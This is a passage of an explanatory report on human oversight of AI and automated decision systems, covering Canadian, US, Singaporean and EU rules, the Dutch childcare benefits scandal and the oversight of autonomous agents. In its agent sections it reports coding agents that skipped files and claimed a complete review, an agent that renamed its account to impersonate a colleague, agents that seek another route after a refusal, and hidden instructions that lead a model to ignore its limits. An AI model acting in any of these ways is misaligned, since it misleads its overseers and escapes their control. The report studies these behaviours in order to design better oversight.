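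Peer review provides a partial check. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first compare the department's answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. They should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The department must publish the review or a summary of it before launch, but it also selects the reviewers and may pay them. In the visa case, the reviewer was the National Research Council, a federal research body. According to Das and colleagues, it mainly examined how IRCC had built the model and paid less attention to how officers made decisions.

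Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that scores its system too low can avoid the check that would reveal the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that manages the workload of employment insurance staff show a raw score of 30 and Level I. If the maximum was then 126, two more points would have taken the model past 25% of the maximum and made a peer review compulsory. There is no sign that anyone scored it wrongly, but two points is a small margin when a single answer can be worth three or four.

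### Why a rough score can still be useful

All these objections rely on information that Canada requires departments to publish. PSPC's assessment shows each question, the answer, the points and the reason, so an outsider can dispute one answer and work out whether a different one would change the level. Nobody can do this with a provider's private judgement that its oversight is "commensurate" with the risk. Two teams that use the method and agree on the facts will also get the same score, and teams that disagree can find which question they answered differently.

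Scores are hard to compare across assessments because the scale keeps changing. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated revisions to the criteria and scoring since 2019. In another set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system meant to reduce a backlog of employment insurance cases, a raw score of 27 led to Level II, while the workload model's 30 led to Level I. The maximum score probably changed, so it is safer to compare percentages within one version of the assessment than points across versions.

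Scores are also easier to compare than oversight. Canada published a register of federal AI systems in November 2025, drawn partly from these assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that they give much information about what the systems can do but largely obscure the discretion and training of the people who use them.

The pay assistant and the visa system both had more human involvement than their scores required. They were at Level II, where the rules printed in PSPC's assessment allow decisions "without direct human involvement". PSPC left every decision to its staff, and IRCC kept officers in charge of refusals. IRCC also chose not to show officers the system's analysis, a step that should reduce automation bias but that no level required. The score sets a minimum, and the departments had their own reasons to exceed it.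 That minimum matters most for a department that is short of staff and would otherwise cut the human review.

### One class in the United States

The US government has a simpler scheme with no score. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025, has a single class of "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Human oversight of the decision does not by itself take a use out of the class, as in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

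The same minimum practices apply to every high-impact use. The agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. The oversight must suit a high-impact use and include a fail-safe where practicable. This requirement is about as open as Article 14(3), and an agency could meet it with a person either in the loop or on the loop. The memorandum has no equivalent to Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision at Level III.

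On paper, US enforcement is stricter than Canada's. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement and document the required practices. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Canada's 2023 directive left the consequences of non-compliance to the Treasury Board's judgement and did not order departments to stop using non-compliant systems.

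The number of published waivers is a poor measure of how well an agency met the deadline. An agency without any may have adopted every practice, or it may have decided that few of its uses were high-impact. That decision depends heavily on the words "principal basis". An American agency using a model like the DWP's, which selects benefit claims for review, could argue that the caseworker's findings are the principal basis for any change to a payment and that the model only selects claims for review. The claimant could answer that the review would not have happened without the model. In Canada, the directive would clearly cover the same model, since the guide on its scope lists triage and fraud scores as examples, and the argument would be about the model's level.

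### Severity on its own axis

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2019 and revised in 2020, is the government's voluntary guidance for private organisations. An organisation rates the probability and severity of harm as low or high and finds its place in a two-by-two matrix. It then chooses between a human in the loop, a human on the loop (which the framework calls "over the loop"), and no human involvement.

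The framework's example is an online shop that recommends food products based on what customers have looked at and bought. A bad recommendation does little harm, however likely it is, so the shop can do without human involvement. A medical system whose errors are both likely and severe needs a person in the loop. The matrix does not settle cases like the insulin pump, whose errors are rare but severe. The organisation then has to consider other factors, including whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it and whether the affected person can seek redress.

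Even so, Singapore's matrix keeps the pump's severity visible however well its maker has documented the data, whereas Canada's total dilutes it. The matrix is less precise, since two assessors may disagree about whether a harm is "high" and have no list of answers to compare. A government could combine the two methods by keeping Canada's points for most systems and adding a rule that any severe and irreversible effect on a person leads to at least Level III, whatever the total.

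In Singapore's framework, the level of human involvement also depends on what is feasible. The framework gives high-speed trading as an example where a person could not approve each action in time. Under Canada's directive, whether a human must make the final decision depends only on the system's risk level. A department that cannot comply must apply to a central review board for an exception and explain why.

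## How do the context of use and the people affected change the judgement?

The same AI technique can need close supervision in one use and hardly any in another. The law firm DLA Piper compares software that optimises a factory's energy consumption with software that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. Both might read the same temperature sensors, but the factory may just waste electricity if the energy software fails, whereas someone could die if the overheating software fails. Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act covers such differences with the words "context of use". To apply this phrase, an assessor has to work out how an error would affect a particular person and what that person could do about it.

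### Aid for a family, insulin for a patient

The Spanish agency AESIA recommends a human in the loop for both of its examples, a system that proposes aid for poor families and a smart insulin pump. Both systems take data about one person or household and produce a number, but the official and the doctor overseeing them face very different tasks.

| | Aid for a poor family | Smart insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
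| Severity of an error | From a small overpayment to unpaid rent | From mild symptoms to death |
| Speed of harm | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours |
| Reversibility | The office can pay arrears, but not undo weeks without money | Doctors can treat a wrong dose if someone notices in time |
| Who notices | The family, if it knows the rules and the amount is too low; perhaps nobody if it is too high | The patient, from symptoms or an alert |
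| Time to step in | Usually days, before the payment | The time before the next injection |

If the official does nothing for a day, the family waits a day, but a patient whose doctor does nothing may go without insulin, which is dangerous too. The hospital therefore needs a doctor whom staff can reach at any hour, and a safe default for when nobody answers. The welfare office can manage with office hours and a deadline. After a flood, however, families need money the same day, so the aid system's deadline would be closer to the pump's.

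AESIA's example also doesn't give the doctor a reliable way to catch a wrong dose. AESIA imagines that the device physically fails, misreads the patient's blood and proposes a wrong dose, but the doctor checks that dose against blood values from the same device. If the false reading looks plausible, even a careful check gives the doctor no reason to reject the dose. The doctor needs a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick test, to catch the error. The official may also be working from a wrong record of the family's income, but has time to telephone and ask.

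AESIA wants the people affected by both systems to receive explanations. Patients should learn what dose they are getting and what it does, as a doctor would explain it at a check-up. Families should learn why they received a certain amount, or why the office refused them and what would have to change for it to accept them. These explanations add another layer of oversight, since a mother who reads that the system counted a job she lost in March can point out an error that the official had no way to see.

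### What assessors ask about the people affected

The severity of an error depends partly on who suffers it. Canada's questionnaire scores whether an effect is reversible, but a month's delay in a payment may be reversible for a family with savings and not for one that loses its home. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18 or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but it leaves the measures open. The provider of an insulin pump would have to consider a small child who cannot describe the symptoms of low blood sugar, and might have the pump send alerts to a parent.

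Assessors also ask whether people can avoid the system. A shopper who dislikes an online shop's recommendations can use another shop, but a claimant cannot choose another benefits agency. According to the tax publisher Nextens, the chair of the Dutch data protection authority said privacy violations by the tax authority are especially serious because citizens have no choice about dealing with the government.

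The judgement also depends on whether the people affected can notice an error and contest it. If software wrongly ranks a job applicant 200th, the applicant gets the same letter as everyone else who was rejected and has no reason to suspect a fault. The employer therefore has to look for such errors, for instance by having someone read a random sample of rejected applications.

Finally, an acceptable average can hide a high error rate in a small group. The hypothetical agency from earlier sections makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 40 of them wrong, or 2%. Suppose 200 of those decisions concern recent immigrants, whose foreign documents the system reads badly, and 22 of these are wrong, which leaves 18 errors among the other 1,800. The error rate is 11% for recent immigrants and 1% for everyone else, although the agency can truthfully report 2% overall.

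Reviewing the immigrants' cases more closely should catch more errors. If staff can check 200 cases a day, a random selection would contain about 4 errors, while the immigrants' cases contain 22. But this helps only if the review protects people, for example by taking place before the agency sends a refusal. If the agency stops payments during a review, immigrants would have to wait for their money because the system works badly for them.

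### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 of the AI Act gives part of this work to the deployer, who knows the setting. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must assess their impact on fundamental rights. It must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they risk. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the authority that enforces the Act.

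The duty applies only to systems on the Annex III list, apart from those for critical infrastructure. It binds public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The welfare office would therefore have to assess its aid system, but a private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants would not. Neither would a hospital whose insulin pump is high-risk only because it is a medical device. For the pump, the Act relies on the provider's risk management to identify vulnerable patients.

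Even where the duty applies, Article 27 does not specify how a finding should change the oversight. The deployer describes its oversight "according to the instructions for use", so a welfare office could find that many of its claimants cannot read the decision letter and still keep the arrangement the provider suggested. Article 14(3) should prevent this by requiring oversight to match the context, but that duty falls mainly on the provider, who may never see the assessment.

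A list of groups can also miss people who belong to more than one. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether Article 27 adequately addresses vulnerability and overlapping disadvantage. An office that considers immigrants and single parents separately may overlook an immigrant single mother, who has less time to appeal and is less likely to understand the form.

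The EU loosened the article in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that a deployer may now refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where that assessment already meets a duty under Article 27. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that deployers might cite that assessment and skip the rest. In EDRi's experience, most data protection assessments concentrate on data security, and some harms have nothing to do with personal data. An assessment of the aid system might establish that the office stores income records safely without covering whether a family could live through a month's delay. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may be able to demand more.

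The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the deployer of an Annex III system. The right applies if a decision relied on the system's output, had legal or similarly significant effects on the person and, in that person's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so people can still demand an explanation when a human signed off on the decision.

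The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. "The system rated your application as high-risk and an officer agreed" would not meet this standard, because it describes the system's role but gives the applicant nothing to dispute. Article 86 also limits the right to an explanation. It again excludes critical infrastructure, allows further exceptions under national or EU law, and applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already offers something similar. The pump is outside Annex III, so its patients would have to rely on other law for the explanations AESIA recommends.

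### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. About 583,000 households received the benefit, which the state pays in advance and settles later. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The tax authority had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1.

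One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The head of the benefits department said that foreign nationality raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The regulator still found the indicator unnecessary and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, and none of the indicators measured that.

Applications with low scores went through automatically, while civil servants examined those with the highest scores. They could see what the applicant had entered, and they could telephone or ask for documents, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score. They therefore did not know whether there was a good reason for the score, and could not give the parent one. Human review covered the decision about whether an application was wrong, but selection by itself could hold up the payment, so some harm began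 before anyone had looked at the case.

The head of the department told the regulator that the model was meant to catch mistakes early and so spare parents large repayments later. It might have done so in a lenient system, but this one was harsh. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a missing signature or a late contribution to the nursery's fees could lead the tax authority to reclaim everything a family had received. The state covered up to 96% of childcare costs for the poorest families and about a third for the richest, so on fees of €15,000 a year, a poor family could owe €14,400 and a rich one about €5,000 for the same mistake. Anyone labelled a fraudster who had to repay more than €3,000 was automatically treated as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and lost the right to pay in instalments. The tax authority also had to recover enough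 money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming.

Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and people with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately. Amnesty International reports debts, evictions and divorces, but does not attribute all of this harm to the model. The regulator's figures support that caution. Staff said that reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications from each monthly run, which would be about 7,000 over six years, far fewer than the number of parents harmed. The tax authority also described a different rule, under which staff in principle checked every score above 0.8, so the true number of applications reviewed may be higher.

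Staff also selected people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Showing reviewers the model's indicators would have helped, but it would not have protected applicants from staff who, like the model, treated nationality as a sign of fraud. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that adding a person makes a system fairer.

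In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families. The data protection authority received its first tip about nationality in April 2017. That July, the tax authority assured it in writing that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. Nationality was still an indicator in the model in May 2018, and the tax authority did not withdraw its statement until April 2019. The data protection authority published its report more than three years after the first tip.

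A parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing for the discrimination itself. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to Nextens.

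Article 27 might have forced the tax authority to ask which groups its model would affect, but an organisation that gives its regulator a false answer about nationality could easily give the same answer in its own assessment. Article 86 would have given parents a better claim to an explanation, but the reviewers could not have explained the decisions fully because they did not know why the model had selected anyone. For both articles to work, someone outside the team that runs the system has to be able to inspect the indicators and compare error rates between groups.

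Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) records that the government concluded that another of the tax authority's risk models had broken privacy rules. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) reported that a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 because of the risk of discrimination.

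### Two people to confirm a match

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with a face, because the phone only checks whether its user is who they claim to be.

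The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. A police force or border agency cannot exempt itself, because the exception has to come from the law. The exception removes only the two-person requirement, so the rest of Article 14 still applies.

The operational argument for the exception is that there may not be enough time or staff for a second check. A small border post may have one officer on duty at night. Police looking for an armed suspect in a station may lose him while a second officer studies the picture. And a match may lead only to a request for identity papers, which would reveal most mistakes.

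Suppose that 10,000 travellers pass an airport's cameras in a day and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system recognises all 10 and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, about 10 people. The first officer rejects 80% of the false matches and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. This leaves, on average, about 2 innocent travellers and 9.5 wanted ones. A second officer with the same skill, who judges separately, would have only these 11 or 12 matches to check. The second check would spare between one and two innocent people a day and miss one wanted person about every two days.

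The burden therefore depends on the number of matches, not the number of travellers. A dozen extra checks a day would be hard to call disproportionate at a large airport, but at a post with one officer the rule could mean that nobody acts on a match at all. The benefit is probably somewhat smaller than in the example, because the system's false matches tend to be people who look alike, so both officers may make the same mistake.

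The objection to the exception is that it weakens protection where people have the least recourse. If a camera wrongly identifies a shop customer as a thief, the customer can complain, call a lawyer or go home. An asylum seeker may not speak the language or know that an AI system was involved, and may be in detention or out of the country before anyone reviews the case. The reasoning behind Article 14(3) implies that such a setting needs more oversight.

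Other rules partly make up for the loss in police work. Under Article 26, police who use recorded footage to search for a suspect or convicted person generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. These safeguards apply to criminal investigations, not to ordinary asylum interviews or passport checks.

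For whole sectors, the objection is stronger than the operational argument. Urgency and short staffing justify acting on one officer's confirmation in some situations, but they give an asylum office with weeks to decide no more reason for an exception than a shopping centre has. A national law could limit the exception to urgent cases and require a second person to confirm the match soon afterwards, before any detention or refusal of entry becomes final. Article 14(5) allows either this narrow exception or a blanket one.

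### When the setting changes and the system does not

An assessment can go out of date even if the software does not change. HMRC's data matching, for example, stayed much the same after the pilot, but the staffing and checks around it changed. The public can also change how a system is used, as when people began to ask ChatGPT, a general chatbot, for personal advice.

Some of these changes have greater legal consequences under the AI Act than others. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it modifies the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by turning a general text-analysis tool into one that ranks job applicants. A substantial modification can also require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But the definition in Article 3 refers to "a change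 to an AI system". It would probably not apply if a welfare office kept the same software for the same purpose and dismissed half of its reviewers, because only the setting would have changed.

Article 27 partly fills this gap for the deployers it covers, who must update their rights assessment when they consider that any of its elements has changed, including the groups affected, the frequency of use and the oversight. This would cover the dismissal of the reviewers, if the office recognises the change as relevant. But the duty is to update information, and the article does not require the office to pause the system or ask the provider whether the old oversight is still enough. AESIA recommends regular risk assessments throughout a system's life and special attention to new versions. Assessments timed by date or software release may still miss a change in staffing.

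Deployers could deal with this by deciding in advance what will trigger a new assessment. One makes sense when the system starts to affect a group that the original tests did not cover, such as children using a pump tested on adults. It also makes sense when more depends on the output, because the same error rate does much more harm if a flag that used to lead to a letter now stops a payment. A third trigger is any change that weakens human oversight, such as having fewer reviewers, giving each of them more cases or closing a telephone line for complaints.

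Some of these triggers can be numbers. Suppose the welfare office planned for 10 officials who each review 40 proposals a day, or about 12 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. If 5 officials handle the same 400 proposals, they have 6 minutes per case. The office could decide before launch that it will reassess whenever the average falls below 10 minutes, or when the share of overturned proposals in one group of families moves well away from the share in the others. A manager would then have to justify carrying on as before, whereas without a threshold the person asking for a review usually has to make the case.

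## How should oversight change when a system acts with more autonomy?

A system's autonomy is how much it does before a person has to act, which is separate from its risk. Suppose a company uses AI to pay its suppliers, and the system occasionally misreads an invoice for €480 as €4,800. Each mistake costs the same at any level of autonomy, but autonomy affects how many mistakes take effect before anyone notices one, and whether anyone can still undo them.

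| How the company uses the system | What has happened when a person first looks | What that person can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| It advises, and a clerk makes each payment | The system has proposed a payment | Everything |
| It pays at 5 p.m. unless a clerk cancels | Payments are waiting in a queue | Everything before 5 p.m.; afterwards the supplier has to return the money |
| It works as an agent and handles invoices from start to finish | It may have paid hundreds of invoices, changed the accounts and written to suppliers | The accounts, perhaps the payments, but not the emails |

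If the clerk goes home sick at noon, no more payments go out under the adviser, but the other two systems keep paying every bill. The agent may also build on a mistake, for example by telling the supplier that the bill is settled.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI system that plans, uses external tools and carries out a series of actions with reduced human involvement. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy". These levels range from a person confirming every action to the agent completing all the steps alone.

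Errors have more room to spread when a task takes many steps. If each step is correct 99% of the time and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance that every step is correct falls below half at 69 steps. Real agents sometimes recover from errors, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found little sign of this in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and because the sample included only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

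Such errors are also hard to undo. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked only at the end would have seen an agent waiting for a reply, and resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name.

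### Setting oversight for each action

Nannini and colleagues argue that because one agent can do both trivial and dangerous things, the level of oversight must be set to suit each action before the agent carries it out. Depending on the type of action and the circumstances at the time, oversight could range from a later audit to live supervision to advance approval by someone with the authority to decide. For example, a credit score close to the cut-off for a loan would need more oversight than one far above it.

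The paper presents matching oversight to individual actions as a requirement of Article 14, although the article matches oversight to the system and does not mention individual actions. This interpretation is reasonable for agents, but no regulator has to accept it, and the paper acknowledges that no existing software fully does what it describes. Under the paper's approach, a person must approve an action in advance only when it is so hard to reverse, or affects people's rights so much, that the residual risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

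Here is how a company might apply the idea to an agent that reads an invoice, emails the supplier and makes the payment.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What raises the risk | Possible oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | There is nothing to undo, unless the agent passes the contents on | Personal data, or hidden instructions to the agent | Access to the invoice folder only, and a log that staff check later |
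| Send the email | No | A new recipient, an attachment or a promise | Automatic for standard receipts; approval for anything else |
| Pay €4,800 | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | A large amount, or a new bank account | Approval by someone authorised to spend that much |

The agent can keep working while the payment waits for approval. Nannini and colleagues propose holding back only the actions that depend on the payment, and checking those again before they run. The email telling the supplier it has been paid would wait, but the agent could continue with the next supplier's invoice. Approval then delays less work, so the company has less reason to drop it.

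Judging actions one at a time can miss danger that comes from their combination. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a false notice that the supplier has changed banks. Reading the invoice does no harm, and the payment looks routine to a manager who sees only the supplier's name and the amount. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Here, the approval request would have to show that the account number is new and came from the invoice.

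An invoice agent that can read the payroll and write to suppliers could email the payroll to a supplier. Nannini and colleagues report a rule from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, that addresses this risk. An agent should not combine three things without human oversight: processing input from untrusted sources, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people. This invoice agent does all three. The company can break the combination without requiring any approvals by removing the agent's access to the payroll.

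### Settling the limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, place most oversight before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved each message, but she would find some harms too late if she only reviewed overall patterns afterwards.

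They suggest that she first write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule settles the matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She might forbid it to forward unpublished manuscripts, tell it that supervising students is a priority, and require it to ask when it is unsure. She then reads the record of its actions and revises her instructions.

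This can catch a problem that approving each action separately would miss. In their example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, but the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. Since no single refusal would look wrong on an approval screen, the group leader can see the pattern only by comparing a week of refusals with what she wanted the agent to protect. The two proposals are compatible, because her fourth instruction determines when the agent has to ask for approval.

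One objection is that written limits and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that an organisation could adopt them only to satisfy a regulator, without changing what the agent does. They think their framework makes this pretence easier to identify but does not prevent it. They would postpone deploying a high-risk agent if the technology cannot keep it within its limits, or if nobody can check its record against them. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test whether people can carry out the oversight it describes.

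One experiment suggests that people find it hard to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for an agent before it began work. Only 26 of their 140 rules allowed or prohibited an action outright; the other 114 required the agent to ask before acting. Some of this caution was sensible, because three of the categories of action included both actions the task required and actions that went too far. But a ban on using private data would have blocked every excessive action of that type without blocking anything the task needed.

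Limits on an agent also have to work when the model ignores its instructions. Nannini and colleagues point out that the instruction "do not delete files" is not a security control, because a hidden instruction in a document may lead the model to ignore it. An agent that summarises emails should have read-only access. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Remy Wehrung argued that the first question is why an agent received a dangerous set of permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes a tool for recording agents' actions, replied that outsiders cannot check the justification for those permissions without seeing what the agent did. Both are right, and a log of actions is useful whether or not a company buys that tool.

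### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers have more experience overseeing agents than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set permissions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the code and ran tests. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. How closely they reviewed the result depended on its use. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent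 "run wild" on a prototype.

Because reading everything took too long, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge.

Tests are the most defensible of these shortcuts if a person has checked the tests, a condition several developers recognised. Relying on the agent's own account is riskier. Wang and colleagues cite research in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The last shortcut fails when a second opinion would be most useful. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they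 had not known a month earlier, found that the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because their tasks were small and quick. But agents can take on ever longer tasks. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI models complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that nearly all the oversight research it uses predates agents that work for long periods. Checking only the finished work was reasonable when an agent wrote one function, but after a day's worth of work, the reviewer has far more to read and an early mistake has had longer to spread.

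### Why equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review

If people cannot check everything, it matters how reliably a system reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at the company Scale AI in *READY or Not*, using 16 systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and reported its confidence in the answer. Answers above a chosen confidence level would stand, and a clinician would review the rest. The researchers chose the level using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

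Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The target was for the system and its reviewers together to be right at least 76% of the time. To meet it, reviewers had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The following formula shows how systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review.

*reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers*

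Two systems with the same overall accuracy can differ in the accuracy of the answers accepted without review, depending on whether their wrong answers are the ones with low confidence. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 would state more confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The published results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right, and 78% of GPT-5.4's. In 100 cases, Sonnet 5 would leave about 11 wrong answers among the 70 that nobody reviewed. GPT-5.4 would leave about 13 among 61, even though people would review more of its answers.

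The size of the gap is less certain than its cause. Both arrangements exceeded the target, with estimated reliability of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. This happened because Chatrath and colleagues required a statistical safety margin and because systems tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, which leaves a deployer only a few levels of review to choose from. The limited choice penalised Qwen-3.7-Plus, which needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better.

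The calculation also assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but the researchers did not measure this. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need about 81%. If reviewers were tired and right 75% of the time, only Sonnet 5's would qualify, because GPT-5.4's estimated reliability would be about 77%, just above the target but without the required safety margin. A deployer that compares systems by accuracy alone would miss this difference too.

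### Do frequent requests teach people to approve without reading?

Approval in advance protects nobody if the person approving doesn't read the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users repeatedly approve prompts to let the agent continue, and gradually stop paying attention. This approval fatigue resembles automation bias, except that the number of requests wears people down whether or not they trust the system. Each request also delays the job the user is trying to finish.

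A system that asks for approval too often can end up with no human reviewing its actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports don't show how often this mode causes problems.

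The usual reply is that a few well-chosen checks work better than many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that asks a person three hundred times can be less safe than one that asks five times, because the person may be clicking by habit when a harmful action comes up. If the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and asks before each reading, email and payment, a clerk gets 600 requests and has 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If it asks about only 15 or so unusual payments and emails, the clerk can spend ten minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours.

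But asking less often isn't enough. In the experiment with rules written in advance, users saw fewer prompts about excessive actions than under the other designs, yet approved more of those actions. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the agent carried out. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue, because users saw prompts only for actions they had earlier asked to decide on. But it suggests that people don't always read requests carefully, even when there are few of them.

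Which actions the company checks matters as much as how many it checks. An agent's own doubts are an incomplete guide, since even Sonnet 5 left about 11 errors per 100 audits among the cases nobody reviewed. Something flagged a problem in only 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The company should therefore also choose checks by the consequences of an action, which it can often judge beforehand. For example, it should check a payment to a new account even when the agent reports no doubt.

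An approval request has to show what the action will do. In 31 of the reports about files, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, and a command that looks like routine installation can run anything hidden in a script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. If a clerk approves a thousand payments in a row, the company therefore shouldn't take this as proof that the agent no longer needs approval. A refusal has to cover the purpose as well as the particular action, because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal when a user refuses permission.

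On this evidence, rare checks are better than constant ones if the company also limits what can go wrong between checks. It could let the agent pay known suppliers up to €500 at a time and €5,000 a day, and have the bank enforce both limits. A day of unnoticed payment mistakes could then cost at most €5,000. The company can't cap the harm from an email in the same way, so a person would still need to read any email to a new recipient before the agent sends it.

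## How can an assessor tell whether human oversight works?

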